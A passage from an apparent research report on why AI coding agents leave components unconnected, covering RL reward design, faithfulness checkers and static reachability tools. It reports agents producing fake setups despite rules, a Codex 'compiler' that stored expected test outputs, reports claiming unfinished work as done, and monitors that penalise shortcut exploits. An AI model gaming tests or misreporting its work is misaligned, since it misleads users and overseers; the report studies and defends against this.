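Matter then added a rule to SetupX that banned replacements and told the agent to report that the setup was impossible. The tests ran Qwen3.5 Plus eight times on each version of the prompt. All 16 runs without the rule produced a fake, as did 15 of the 24 runs with it. When the same rule was in the project's contributor guide, 21 of 24 runs produced a fake, and many agents never opened the guide.

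A direct rule worked much better when the agent also had a clear way to stop and report the problem. Matter built a simple harness with both and found no cheating in 16 runs with Qwen3.5 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. This is a small sample. Even if agents still cheated in 10% of runs, a set of 16 would show no cheating nearly one time in five.

The combination worked in the two existing harnesses only after both offered stopping as a tool that the agent could call, like the tools for editing files or running commands. In Repo2Run, Matter also had to replace the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests. Telling an agent that it may report failure seems to achieve little if the rest of its instructions treat passing tests as the goal.

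For an agent that knows a connection is missing, a similar option might be a status such as "built but not yet in use". An agent that wrongly believes the component is connected would not choose that status, so it needs a question that makes it check. At UpSquad, the agent that wrote the code found its own stub once it had to list production callers.

A separate checker can also compare the agent's report with the record of its work. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each claim in a report and look for evidence in the agent's earlier messages and commands. FaithDetector scored 93% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. GPT-6 Astra scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

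Advani had much less success using language models to judge whether an agent had completed its task. The best judge scored 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the judges took confident closing messages as evidence of completion. These judges were older models and the task was different, so FaithDetector's better result may not be due to its method alone.

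In the simplest version of the shop example, comparing the agent's claim with its record would be enough to show that the claim is false. The agent claims that the discount is in place, but the record contains no edit to `checkout.py`. The comparison is less reliable for form (b), where the record contains a call to `apply_discount()` in `price_order()`. A detector would have to detect that nothing calls `price_order()`, and the agent may never have checked for callers.

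## Could training rewards produce unconnected components?

Many of the agents described so far stopped once a component's own tests passed, and their training may have taught them to do so. Developers train coding models with reinforcement learning, in which software scores each attempt at a task and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This score, called the reward, usually depends on tests. If those tests never check that the component is connected to the rest of the system, an attempt that leaves out the connection can earn the full reward.

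Training rewards are a plausible but untested explanation for unconnected components. No one seems to have published an experiment that trained models on different rewards and then counted the components they left unconnected. The evidence consists of arithmetic, developers' accounts of how they reward their models, and training experiments that measured something else.

### How a model learns from tests

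Most training tasks of this kind come from real projects. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team prepares them for Alibaba's Qwen models. The team takes a pull request that resolved an issue, separates the developers' fix from their tests, and returns the project to its earlier state. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed version. The model then receives a description of the task, writes its own solution, and is rewarded if the tests pass.

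SWE-Gym, an early collection of such tasks, dates from 2024, and developers still use the method. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on the model of that name, describes tasks with some tests that fail until the work is done and others that already pass and must keep passing. The model's developers also add requirements to the task description so that its solution will fit the tests.

The model attempts each task several times. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, use eight attempts per task in their main training runs. The training process compares each attempt with the others in its group:

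```text
advantage = (reward - group average) / standard deviation of the group
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Some developers leave out the division. If every attempt in a group passes or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

### Eight attempts at the discount

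Suppose a model makes eight attempts to add the shop's discount. In four, it writes a correct `apply_discount()` and connects it to `checkout()`. In two, it writes the same function but doesn't connect it. In the last two, it writes a function that returns every total unchanged.

The four unit tests import `apply_discount()` directly, so they can pass even if nothing else calls it. Six of the eight attempts pass and score 1, and the other two score 0. The average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, or +0.58, whether or not a customer would get the discount.

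This table shows how the advantages change under other rewards.

| Reward | Connected (4 attempts) | Unconnected (2) | Wrong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all four unit tests pass | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1 if the unit tests and one end-to-end test pass | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Share of those five tests that pass | +0.82 | 0.00 | −1.63 |
| Four unit tests, minus a small cost per token | +0.56 | +0.61 | −1.73 |

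When unit tests alone determine the reward, training makes correct functions more likely whether or not they are connected, and it does not favor the connected ones. If training eliminated the wrong attempts and kept the other two kinds in the same proportion, unconnected attempts would rise from a quarter of the total to a third. The model would produce more unconnected components, even though the share of correct solutions that lack the connection would stay the same.

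One end-to-end test can reverse the advantage of the unconnected attempts, but its effect depends on how the developers combine the test results. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that gives credit for passing some of the tests, so that the model can learn from incomplete solutions. Under a simple version of that rule, the unconnected attempts pass four tests out of five and score 0.8, exactly the group average, so training would neither encourage nor discourage them.

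### When leaving the connection out pays better

The last row of the table adds a penalty for length. Suppose an attempt loses 0.01 reward for every 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and that an unconnected or wrong attempt takes 5,000 tokens. A connected attempt takes 7,000 because the agent also has to read and edit `checkout.py`. The rewards are then 0.93 for connected attempts, 0.95 for unconnected ones and −0.05 for wrong ones, so leaving the connection out earns slightly more reward than making it.

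The difference can become much larger once the model stops making mistakes. In a group of four connected and four unconnected attempts, the average reward is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the connected attempts get an advantage of −1 and the unconnected ones +1. Without the penalty, all eight would have scored 1 and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer, avoids this problem. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor does not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so magnifies small differences in behaviour when every attempt is equally correct. Without this division, the advantages in the example would be only −0.01 and +0.01.

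Cursor does charge for length, though. Its formula is:

```text
cost = ((1 + kx)^(1 - q) - 1) / (k(1 - q))
```

*x* combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt uses, while *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. The penalty rises with length, but less and less steeply. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 2, for example, going from 1 unit of work to 2 adds about 0.17 to the penalty, but going from 10 to 11 adds only 0.008. The pressure to save a step is therefore strongest on short tasks, so a length penalty is a weaker explanation for missing connections in large jobs, such as SAM's automatic task feature.

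Cursor reports that Composer learned efficient habits from this penalty, such as making several tool calls at once, but doesn't report that it began to omit necessary work. Cursor also penalises the model for leaving items on its to-do list unfinished, which could discourage omissions. An agent that listed "call the discount from `checkout()`" would have a reason to do it, though one that never listed the step would avoid the to-do list penalty.

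*CoHARL* (2026), a method that trains a model and its harness together, also applies a length penalty when it trains on software projects, as Cursor does in its training.

A rule that protects existing behaviour could have a similar effect. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a reward that gives partial credit for the requested behaviour but falls to zero if any previously passing test fails. Creating `pricing.py` is unlikely to break anything, but editing `checkout()` to use it might. If that edit broke an existing test one time in ten and no test checked the connection, connected attempts would receive an average reward of 0.9, compared with 1 for unconnected attempts.

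Tests that run through a demo can leave a whole library unrewarded. In the Microsoft table experiment, disabling an unused part of the library changed no test result, so a training reward based on those tests wouldn't have changed either. An attempt whose demo used the library would have earned the same reward as one whose demo contained its own copy, and an attempt with no library at all might have been shorter.

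### Incomplete tests and cheating

None of this requires the agent to cheat. The Qwen Team distinguishes two ways a bad solution can earn a reward. The tests may cover too little, so an ordinary mistake passes, or the agent may actively exploit a weakness, for example by finding the original developers' fix online or changing the tests. In 2025, Baker and colleagues reported exploits by coding models trained with reinforcement learning.

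The SpecBench experiments contain clear examples of both. Asked to write a C compiler, Codex instead stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program and returned the stored output, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. On another task, agents built databases in which each type of query worked, but the parts did not share the information needed to combine them. One of these databases passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not consider the second kind of failure deliberate, and they found it much more often than the first.

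An unconnected discount function is like the database. The four unit tests are correct, and the agent passes them by writing a correct function. For a similar reason, Ma and colleagues reject the label "reward hacking" for their table experiment.

The two problems need different remedies. The Qwen Team built a monitor that searched the records of training attempts for suspicious actions, such as opening the original pull request, and reduced the reward when it found them. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed with the help of such shortcuts fell from 29% to 0.6%. The monitor would probably find nothing suspicious in an agent that wrote `apply_discount()`, tested it and submitted the work without connecting the function to the rest of the system.

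Tests that accept wrong solutions are common in training data. Liu and colleagues had an AI auditor examine 17,861 training tasks whose tests correctly separated the old code from the developers' fix. In 5,351 of them (30%), a plausible but wrong solution still earned the full reward. They point out that developers write such tests when they already have the fix, usually to stop an old fault from returning rather than to reject every wrong solution.

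That figure shows what the tests would accept, but models may submit such solutions much less often. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 solutions used to train an open coding agent. Each had passed its tests but differed from the reference fix. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of them wrong. Neither study counted how many of the wrong solutions were unconnected components.

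### Other ways to grade the work

*CodeMidas* (2026) describes a 2025 method, SWE-RL, that rewards similarity to the developers' own patch instead of passing tests. This looks promising for getting agents to connect components because the developers' patch would include the edit to `checkout()`.

Leaving out the connection could lower a similarity score only slightly. If similarity meant the share of matching lines, an unconnected attempt at the discount would score 4 out of 6, because the function needs four lines and connecting it needs two. If the component had 200 lines and still needed only two to connect it, the score would be 99%. A correct solution written in another style could easily score lower. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends running the code wherever possible and using similarity only as a supplement.

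A rubric, or list of grading criteria, can give the connection more weight. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) has a model write criteria for each issue, including which functions the agent should change and which interfaces it should update. For the shop, one criterion could be that `checkout()` must charge the discounted total. The criteria in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) would be less useful because they cover how the agent works, such as whether it follows the prescribed workflow and avoids repeating errors. An agent can meet such criteria and still omit the call.

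The model that writes the rubric also has to identify `checkout()` as important. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), the model explores the project before writing the rubric. According to Scale Labs, performance dropped significantly without this step. With it, the rubric ranked a solution that passed the tests above one that failed them in about 89% of comparisons, and it also exposed faults that the tests missed. But the 89% measures agreement with the tests, so a rubric that correctly rejected an unconnected component would score lower if the tests had accepted it.

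Another option is to have a model inspect the finished program. The Qwen Team tried this for projects that agents had written from scratch. At first the evaluating model often just read the code. When told to run tests, it mostly wrote tests of single functions and, like the agents it was grading, neglected to check that the parts worked together. Projects that were broken as a whole still received high scores.

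With instructions to test the whole program, the evaluator picked the best of up to four versions of a project 64% of the time, up from 58%. But on average across all the projects, its picks fell short of the best versions by about as much as before. After further changes to the prompt, its accuracy reached 67%.

For web pages, the Qwen Team uses a judge that operates the page in a browser. One model plans clicks and other actions, software carries them out, and another model grades the recorded result. Such a judge could press "Pay" and detect that the charge was still 120, though it would accept a duplicate of form (d). It worked better as a training reward than judges that looked only at code and screenshots. Models learned to satisfy those judges by writing longer code.

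Users can also supply the reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' responses to Composer's work into training signals. A shop owner's complaint about the price could lower the reward for an unconnected discount function. But Cursor also measures how often the agent's edits remain in a project. An unconnected function breaks nothing, so it may remain unnoticed for years.

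These accounts show that many developers now combine several kinds of reward, but they do not describe how Anthropic and OpenAI trained the Claude and GPT models in the table experiment.

### What training experiments have measured

Ma and colleagues ask whether training on test results made agents neglect the library, but say their experiment can't answer this. In the closest training experiment, Liu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for 4,889 tasks whose original tests accepted wrong solutions. They then trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with the original tests and another with the stronger ones, keeping the tasks otherwise identical.

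The model trained on the stronger tests did better on new tasks at every stage compared. After 200 updates, it solved 59.1% of a standard set of programming problems, while the model trained on the original tests had not exceeded 55.5% after 350. During training, however, the model with the original tests appeared to be ahead, partly because those tests accepted some wrong solutions. By update 250, it had apparently mastered 41% of its tasks, compared with 29% for the other model.

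The reward tests therefore affected how well the model worked on other projects. But most comparisons in the paper are based on a single training run. The stronger tests also rejected many kinds of wrong solutions, so a higher overall score doesn't show whether the model became better at connecting components.

A second experiment found almost no effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Chuyifei Zhang trained a still smaller model on 250 short Python exercises. One version had to pass about three tests per exercise, and the other had to pass a separate set of about 100. Across five training runs of each version, average scores on new exercises differed by 0.2 percentage points. Two other small models also showed no substantial difference. Each exercise asked for a single function, so the experiment did not test whether a model connects the components it builds.

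The experiment's weaker tests accepted many wrong programs, but those programs did not become more common as training went on. The models had already written the same kinds of wrong programs before this training began. Zhang concludes that the reward probably selected existing mistakes rather than teaching the models to exploit the tests, though longer training or larger models might produce a different result.

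If the same is true of unconnected components, the reward's main fault may be failing to correct a habit the model already has. That would match the first row of the discount table. But reinforcement learning sometimes does more than select among existing habits. Cursor found that training also increased the share of problems Composer could solve at least once in several attempts, which suggests the model had gained new abilities.

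Cursor's work with user feedback is the best evidence that a reward can teach an agent to avoid edits. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the code that its Composer model changed, and the model wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. An agent could learn to leave `checkout()` alone in the same way. However, Composer asked questions in these cases rather than reporting unfinished work as done.

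### Explanations that do not depend on the reward

Dividing a job among agents can leave out a connection regardless of how the models were trained. In SAM, no agent was assigned to start Claude Code. But agents also leave some code unreached when they have the whole job, which suggests that dividing the work isn't the main cause. This happened with the agents in BOBA-Bench, which received complete requests, and with the single agent that built Octomind's copy button.

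An agent can also lose track of a step. When a session becomes too long for the model's context window, the harness may replace earlier messages with a summary, and a summary that leaves out "connect this to `checkout()`" could be enough to cause the failure. Composer writes its own summaries, and Cursor trains it to write better ones by applying the final reward to the summaries as well as the code. This training helps only if the reward depends on the information that was left out. Lost context should cause more failures in long sessions than in short ones. It is a poor explanation for a missing call in a task as small as the discount, where both files easily fit in the context window.

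It is harder to tell whether training rewards cause an agent's caution about existing code. Programmers often ask for small changes, and Cursor's report describes a good agent as one that makes only the changes a task needs. An agent that takes this too far may prefer adding a new file to editing the payment code. That preference could come from a reward that penalizes broken tests, from the user's instructions, or from examples of careful programming. If the instructions are the cause, explicitly permitting the agent to edit `checkout()` should reduce the problem without retraining.

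Before reinforcement learning, models learn from existing text and code. Tutorials often present a function and its tests without a surrounding program, and developers sometimes add a component in one commit and connect it in a later one. A model that imitates either pattern could write a component and stop before connecting it. None of the training experiments above tested this possibility. The simplest check would be to give the same tasks to a model before and after reinforcement learning.

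A harness that selects programs using incomplete tests can favour a bad one even when the model never changes. Without doing any training, Zhao and colleagues combined coding agents with software that repeatedly prompted them for improvements and kept versions based on their scores on the visible tests. During the search that produced the fake C compiler, Codex had also written a genuine one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software selected the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

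Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed results in those experiments. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Some agents may therefore fail to connect parts because the work is too difficult for them, whatever the tests reward.

### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would start with identical copies of one model and a set of tasks that each require a new component and an edit to existing code. Each task would describe the result a user should get, such as a lower charge at checkout, so that a missing connection would clearly be a failure.

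One group of copies would train on tests that call the component directly. Another would train on the same number of tests, but some would go through the program's entry point. Both sets should catch the same faults in a component, but only the second should fail a component because it is unconnected. Researchers could check this before training by running both sets on prepared solutions. Two more groups would repeat the comparison with a penalty for length.

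The researchers would then give all the models new tasks from other projects, without supplying any tests. They would replace each correct component with a no-op to check whether the program depended on it. They would also record whether the agent had reported the task as done. A copy with no reinforcement learning would provide the starting rate.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Direct tests raise the rate of unconnected components above the starting rate | The reward teaches or strengthens the habit |
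| Direct tests leave the rate unchanged, and tests through the program lower it | The habit comes from elsewhere, and the usual reward fails to correct it |
| The rate rises only with a length cost | The cost is responsible |
| All groups have similar rates | The reward matters little, at least in this setting |

The tasks would have to be ones where agents make the mistake fairly often. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% probability would take about 2,300 correct components per group, while a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200. Each group would also need several separate training runs, because runs can differ by chance. The runs need not be prohibitively expensive, since Liu and colleagues trained their models on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

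To help test the rival explanations, researchers could give the same trained models whole and divided tasks, short and long sessions, and different harnesses. If dividing a task changed the rate of unconnected components much more than changing the reward did, better planning would probably prevent more missing connections than new training tests would.

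## How can unconnected code be found by analysing the source?

You can look for an unconnected component without running the program, because the source contains the component's definition but no working path to it. The check is quick enough to repeat after every change an agent makes. The simplest version is a search for the component's name.

### Searching for callers outside the tests

In the shop, a text search for the discount function gives this:

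```text
$ grep -r "apply_discount" --include="*.py" .
./pricing.py:def apply_discount(total):
./test_pricing.py:from pricing import apply_discount
./test_pricing.py:    assert apply_discount(120) == 108
./test_pricing.py:    assert apply_discount(200) == 180
./test_pricing.py:    assert apply_discount(100) == 100
./test_pricing.py:    assert apply_discount(40) == 40

$ grep -r "apply_discount" --include="*.py" --exclude="test_*.py" .
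./pricing.py:def apply_discount(total):
```

The first search finds six lines, but five are in the test file and the sixth is the definition, so nothing outside the tests calls the function. Leaving the tests out of the search makes this obvious. A script that counted tests as callers would miss it, and each unit test the agent added would make the function look more heavily used.

The filtered search also detects form (d), in which `checkout()` has its own copy of the rule, even though an end-to-end test would pass. The search is inconclusive for form (b), where it finds a call in `price_order()`, and for form (c), where it finds a call in `checkout()` itself.

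Vulture, a tool that finds unused Python code, automates this kind of search. It records every name that the files define or use, then reports the names that are defined but never used. If the shop's owner ran it on the whole project, it would not report the discount function, because the tests use it. If the owner excluded the test files, Vulture would report the function as unused with "60% confidence".

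Vulture gives every unused function the same 60% confidence, which its documentation calls a very rough estimate. The documentation's sample configuration sets the minimum confidence to 80, so a team that copied it would never see a report about an unused function. The tool also matches names without checking which part of the program they belong to. If the shop had a `Coupon` class with a method also called `apply_discount`, Vulture would count calls to that method as uses of the unconnected function and wouldn't report it.

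For JavaScript and TypeScript, Knip follows imports from a list of entry files and reports files and exports that nothing uses. Knip's *Configuring Project Files* explains that its plugins for test runners add test files to that list automatically. Knip's *Production Mode* points out that production code is therefore not reported when only a test imports it. Once the team has marked which files it ships, the `--production` option excludes the tests. It also excludes Storybook's demonstration pages, which helps find interface parts, such as a button, that have a demonstration page but appear nowhere in the product.

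Comparing such a tool's reports with and without the tests identifies functions that only tests use, which neither run shows alone. These functions appear in the report when the tests are excluded and disappear when the tests are included. Some will be test helpers, but the shop's `apply_discount()` would also be among them.

Asking a language model whether a function looks necessary can't replace searching for its callers. *What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,343 Python methods that agents had added in pull requests. Developers deleted 2.6% of them before merging, and 9.9% of those in pull requests that they revised. The researchers showed GPT-4o the source of each method and asked whether developers would keep it. GPT-4o identified only 2.6% of the deleted methods, and in one case cited a deleted method's type hints and clear names as reasons to keep it.

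GPT-4o is an old model, and the prompt gave it little chance of success, because whether a function is needed depends on the code around it. Watanabe and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on features such as a method's length and name. It identified 82.5% of the deleted methods, but about 95% of the methods it flagged had survived. None of its 23 features was the number of callers a method had. Developers delete methods for many reasons, so none of these figures measures unconnected code.

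### Following calls from the entry points

A caller search looks one step back from the component. Reachability analysis starts at the other end and follows every chain of calls:

1. List the program's entry points, such as the handler of the "Pay" button.
2. Build the call graph.
3. Mark the entry points, then mark every function that a marked function calls. Repeat until there is nothing new to mark.
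4. Report any function that the agent added and that has no mark.

In the shop, this marks `checkout()` and `charge_card()`. In form (b), it leaves `price_order()` and `apply_discount()` unmarked. It also reveals two new functions that call only each other, which a caller search would miss because each has a caller.

Reporting only new functions excludes those that were already unused, such as `spring_sale()`, but it also misses old functions that an agent disconnects by rewriting the code that called them. It is safer to run the analysis before and after the change and compare the lists of unreached functions. Any function that appears only in the later list is either new or was disconnected by the change.

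Entry points can be hard to list. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) had to leave out some of the Python programs they considered for testing this kind of analysis. One program, fabric, declares its entry point in its packaging information, not in its code, so a call graph built by hand reached only 1 of 81 functions from the entry points they had listed. In another, autojump, the starting script has no `.py` extension, and the graph did not include it.

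The opposite mistake is to list too many entry points. Some analyses treat every public function as an entry point, which makes sense for a library because other programs may call any of them. In the shop, that rule would make `apply_discount()` an entry point, so an analysis using it would not report the function as unconnected.

Go's *deadcode* (2025) does this kind of analysis by tracing calls from a program's main function. The main difficulty is a call whose target depends on a value. Suppose the shop were written in Go and `checkout()` called `rule.Apply(total)`, where `rule` might be a `TenPercentOff` or a `SpringSale`. Both rules would look connected if the analysis assumed that the call could reach every `Apply` method in the project.

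According to the Go Blog, the tool narrows this down by recording, as it marks functions, which types of value the marked code converts to a general "rule". If that code never converts a `TenPercentOff` to a rule, the tool leaves its `Apply` method unmarked, even though `checkout()` calls a method of that name. Each newly marked function may add more types or calls, so the tool continues until it finds no new functions to mark or types to record.

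This method is cautious, so the tool sometimes treats a function as live when it can never run. When the tool reports a function as dead, the program can't call it through such values or by looking it up by name at run time. There are a few exceptions, such as calls from assembly code. According to Go's documentation, a function may also be dead on one operating system and live on another.

The `-whylive` option prints a chain of calls from a main function to the component. When an agent says a feature is connected, it is useful to ask for this chain, because a reviewer can see where it starts. But the tool prints only one chain, and a discount that works only for telephone orders would have one too. To check what a particular user gets, a reviewer has to trace from that user's entry point alone. In the shopping-mall system, tracing only from the routes that save a device would not have reached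 the check for duplicate phones.

This table compares the tools.

| Tool | Language | What counts as a use | Leaving out the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulture | Python | Any use of the name in the scanned files | Exclude the test files |
| Knip | JavaScript, TypeScript | An import, followed from an entry file | Mark the shipped files and add `--production` |
| Go's deadcode | Go | A chain of calls from a main function | Nothing to do, since tests are off by default |

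### Why working code can look unreachable

Programs often run functions without an ordinary call that an analysis tool can follow. All of these lines could connect code in the shop:

```python
@app.route("/pay")                  # decorator: the web framework calls pay()
def pay():
    checkout(current_cart())

pay_button.on_click(checkout)       # callback: the button calls checkout()

RULES = {"sale": apply_discount}    # a function stored as a value
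total = RULES["sale"](total)        # and called through the table
```

Each kind of tool has trouble with different lines. Vulture looks for names, so it handles the callback and the table, where the function's name appears. But the name `pay` doesn't appear anywhere in the project after its definition, so Vulture would report `pay()` as unused. Vulture has an option to ignore functions with a given decorator, and its documentation uses the one on `pay()` as an example. A tool that follows calls may instead fail on the table, because it has to work out which function `RULES["sale"]` holds.

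Developers can also suppress Vulture's false alarms with a whitelist, a file containing dummy uses of functions they know are live. Vulture can generate this file automatically from its report. That is risky after an agent's change, because the new whitelist would include the unconnected discount along with the false alarms.

In October 2026, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski measured how severe the false alarms can be. They used Joern, a code-analysis tool popular in security work, on the Python command-line programs asciinema, which records terminal sessions, and Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains. They then ran both programs and recorded which functions executed. They were concerned with security, where wrongly labelling code "unreachable" means that someone dismisses a real warning. For a person looking for unconnected components, the same error is a false alarm.

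| | asciinema | Sublist3r |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the program | 134 | 98 |
| Unreachable according to the Joern graph | 123 | 24 |
| Of those, functions that ran | 113 | 19 |
| Missing links that had to be added to reach them all | 50 | 7 |

At least 132 of the 147 "unreachable" verdicts (90%) were wrong. The true number could be higher, because a function that did not run in these tests might run in others. The researchers designed some of the asciinema test runs after seeing the verdicts, but the project's own integration script, which they left unchanged, already ran 86 of the 123 functions.

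A few missing links caused much of the error in asciinema. When a user types a command such as `record`, the program chooses a class to handle it, roughly like this:

```python
parser.set_defaults(cmd=RecordCommand)   # store the class under the name cmd

command = args.cmd(...)                  # later, create whatever cmd holds
command.execute()                        # and run it
```

Joern did not connect `args.cmd` with `RecordCommand`, so it missed all the code involved in recording a session. Restoring three links around this mechanism, for recording and playback, made 27 of the executed functions reachable. Restoring a fourth link, to a function passed as a parameter's default value, made another 23 reachable. These four links accounted for 50 of the 113 wrong verdicts, while most of the other missing links affected only one function each.

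The number of missing links of a given kind is a poor guide to how many functions the analysis wrongly treats as unreachable. In asciinema, Joern missed 36 links that have no visible call. Most of these were `with` blocks, which run set-up and clean-up code automatically, or properties, which look like stored data but run a function when the program reads them. Restoring all 36 made only 10 functions reachable, while restoring the 26 links that depended on a value, like `args.cmd`, made 67 reachable.

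People also miss such links. The call graphs in the benchmark that both programs came from were built by hand, which took about ten hours per project. For asciinema, the manual graph and Joern both listed the same 66 functions as unreachable, but 57 of them ran. Part of the discrepancy may be a matter of definition, since the manual graph may not count reading a property as a call.

These rates would not hold for Python in general, because the researchers tested only one tool and chose two small programs on which Joern and the hand-built graphs disagreed. Even in Sublist3r, where Joern did better, it wrongly flagged 19 of the 70 functions that ran, which would be a problem in practice. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 functions, 10 of which are unconnected, and the tool finds all 10. At Sublist3r's rate, it would also flag about 270 connected functions, and a developer checking them in order would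 soon stop reading the list.

Call graphs can also contain links that do not exist in the program. When Joern could not determine what kind of object a method belonged to, it sometimes linked the call to every method of that name. In one of the researchers' small test programs, this made a `notify` method look reachable although the program only used a different `notify` method. An unconnected component with a common method name could be missed in the same way.

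### Making the alarms useful

A tool could report "unknown" instead of "unreachable" when there are signs that its graph is unreliable. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a rule that did this if, for example, a function's name marked it as private or its file had few links. The rule corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, mostly because of the function names. It corrected none of the five verdicts that would have led to a security warning being dismissed. Those functions had none of the signs the rule checked for, and the break in the chain was several calls above them, outside the part of the graph it covered.

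It therefore makes sense to follow a flagged function back through its callers until the chain ends, and to examine the function at the top. Searching for that function's name often shows whether it is connected to the rest of the program. In asciinema, the chain for recording ends at `RecordCommand`, and a search for that name finds the line that stores it. In form (b), the chain ends at `price_order()`, and a search for that name finds nothing. One such check can also clear many alarms at once, because the same missing link can cause every function below it to be flagged.

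Another remedy is for the tool to warn where its analysis is incomplete. In *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026) compared the calls that three Java call-graph tools predicted with the calls that programs made when they ran, and found 1,459 that the tools had missed. For a sample of these, a language-model agent proposed a cause and added a warning at the responsible place in the tool's code. Their system accepted a proposal only if it could also reproduce the missed call in a small test program and detect the suspected pattern in the original program as it ran.

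For example, a Java program can load a class by name. One of the tools, OPAL, follows the call if the name is written out in the code, but silently drops it if the name is in a variable. With the warnings added, the three tools flagged between 74% and 92% of the unsoundness in programs that had not been used to create the warnings. Rafieian and colleagues also gave the reports to a coding agent, which rewrote 30 of 47 problem spots so that the tools could follow them. A team could ask its agents to write code the tools can follow from the start, though the study covers only Java.

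Teams should check that a tool finds the kind of fault they are looking for before they rely on it. Microsoft's *Verification-driven tooling prompts for fast-moving codebases* (2026) describes a project in which an AI research agent recommended tools for finding dead code. The team combined four of them, including Vulture and Knip, and only later noticed that none detected unused private class members. The post recommends planting a small example of each kind of dead code, writing down the exact command that should find it, and checking the result.

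Microsoft also recommends planting examples that the tool should leave alone, such as a plug-in that the program loads by name. In the shop, the owner could plant a tested function with no caller and a second function connected through the `RULES` table. A suitable tool reports only the first. The post's list of things to leave alone includes features that a setting can switch on in production, which is reasonable when the aim is to delete dead code. But if an agent has connected the discount behind a setting that is off, customers still pay full price, so anyone checking the agent's claim has to check the setting too.

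### A checker designed for AI-generated code

The call graph is only one way to represent how the parts of a project depend on each other. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, July 2026) presents a checker that builds eight graphs, covering imports, calls, external packages, data formats, configuration, resources such as files, control flow within each function, and web routes. The checker looks for contradictions between the graphs, such as code that reads a setting that no configuration file declares.

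The researchers took 60 tasks from ten open-source projects and generated 336 solutions, giving the models anything from the task description alone to 15 relevant files. The checker found 67 faults. Type checkers caught two of them, and the projects' tests, security scanners and simple text patterns caught none, so the ordinary checks missed 65 (97%). That figure covers only faults the new checker could find. The researchers did not count faults that ordinary checks would catch and the new checker would miss.

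The models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so the counts are weak evidence about current agents. The two models also failed in different ways, with GPT-4o producing all 18 mismatches between files and Claude producing 22 of the 29 resource faults. The resource category includes missing files and functions that sometimes fail to return the value they should.

In at least 20 of the 67 faults, the code used something that was missing, which is the reverse of an unconnected component. Twelve involved undeclared settings, and eight involved packages, modules or functions that did not exist or could not be found.

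The checker's "dead function" test can't find the fault in the shop code. It starts at the first line of each function and checks whether any of the body can run from there. For `apply_discount()`, it would start at `if total > 100` and find that it can reach both `return` lines. The function passes because the test doesn't check whether anything calls it. The test found no dead functions in the 336 solutions. The checker already builds a call graph, which it could search from the program's entry points, but the published algorithm doesn't include that search.

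Its test for disconnected middleware comes closer to finding unconnected code. The checker reports middleware that the project registers but no route file imports. If the framework requires each route file to import its middleware, this would catch a finished login check that nobody applied. But some frameworks, including Django, apply registered middleware to every request without that import, so the finding could be a false alarm. Disconnected middleware is one of four patterns that together account for 18 mismatches, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 18 were disconnected middleware.

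Another test looks for routes that lack a login check when similar routes have one. It reports a route only if at least 90% of its group has the check, so it can't report any route in a group of fewer than ten. In Meiklejohn's social app, where more than 25 routes had no login check, many groups could have fallen below 90%. The test found nothing in the 336 solutions or in 43 AI-generated projects from GitHub. The researchers note that most of those projects applied login checks to the whole application at once, which left no exceptions to find.

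### Code that runs but changes nothing

None of these checks detects form (c). When `checkout()` calls `apply_discount(total)` and ignores the return value, `apply_discount()` still has a caller and a chain of calls leading to it from the "Pay" button. To find the fault, the analysis has to follow values instead of calls.

Program slicing finds unconnected code by starting from a value that matters and working back through the lines that could have affected it. In the shop, that value is the amount passed to `charge_card()`. In form (c), the amount comes from `total`, which comes from the prices in the cart. The line that calls `apply_discount()` is not on this path, so the function has no effect on the charge. After the fix, the amount comes directly from `apply_discount()`.

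Chen and colleagues applied the same idea by hand, or rather by agent, in their October 2026 audit. The repository they examined contains 25 modules named after ideas from cognitive science, such as "theory of mind" and "causal reasoning". They asked four questions about each module:

1. What does it compute, and on which lines?
2. Is that a real algorithm, a table of rules, a simple method under a grander name, an empty stub, or just a name?
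3. Does the result reach any output when the program runs in production?
4. What else does the module change?

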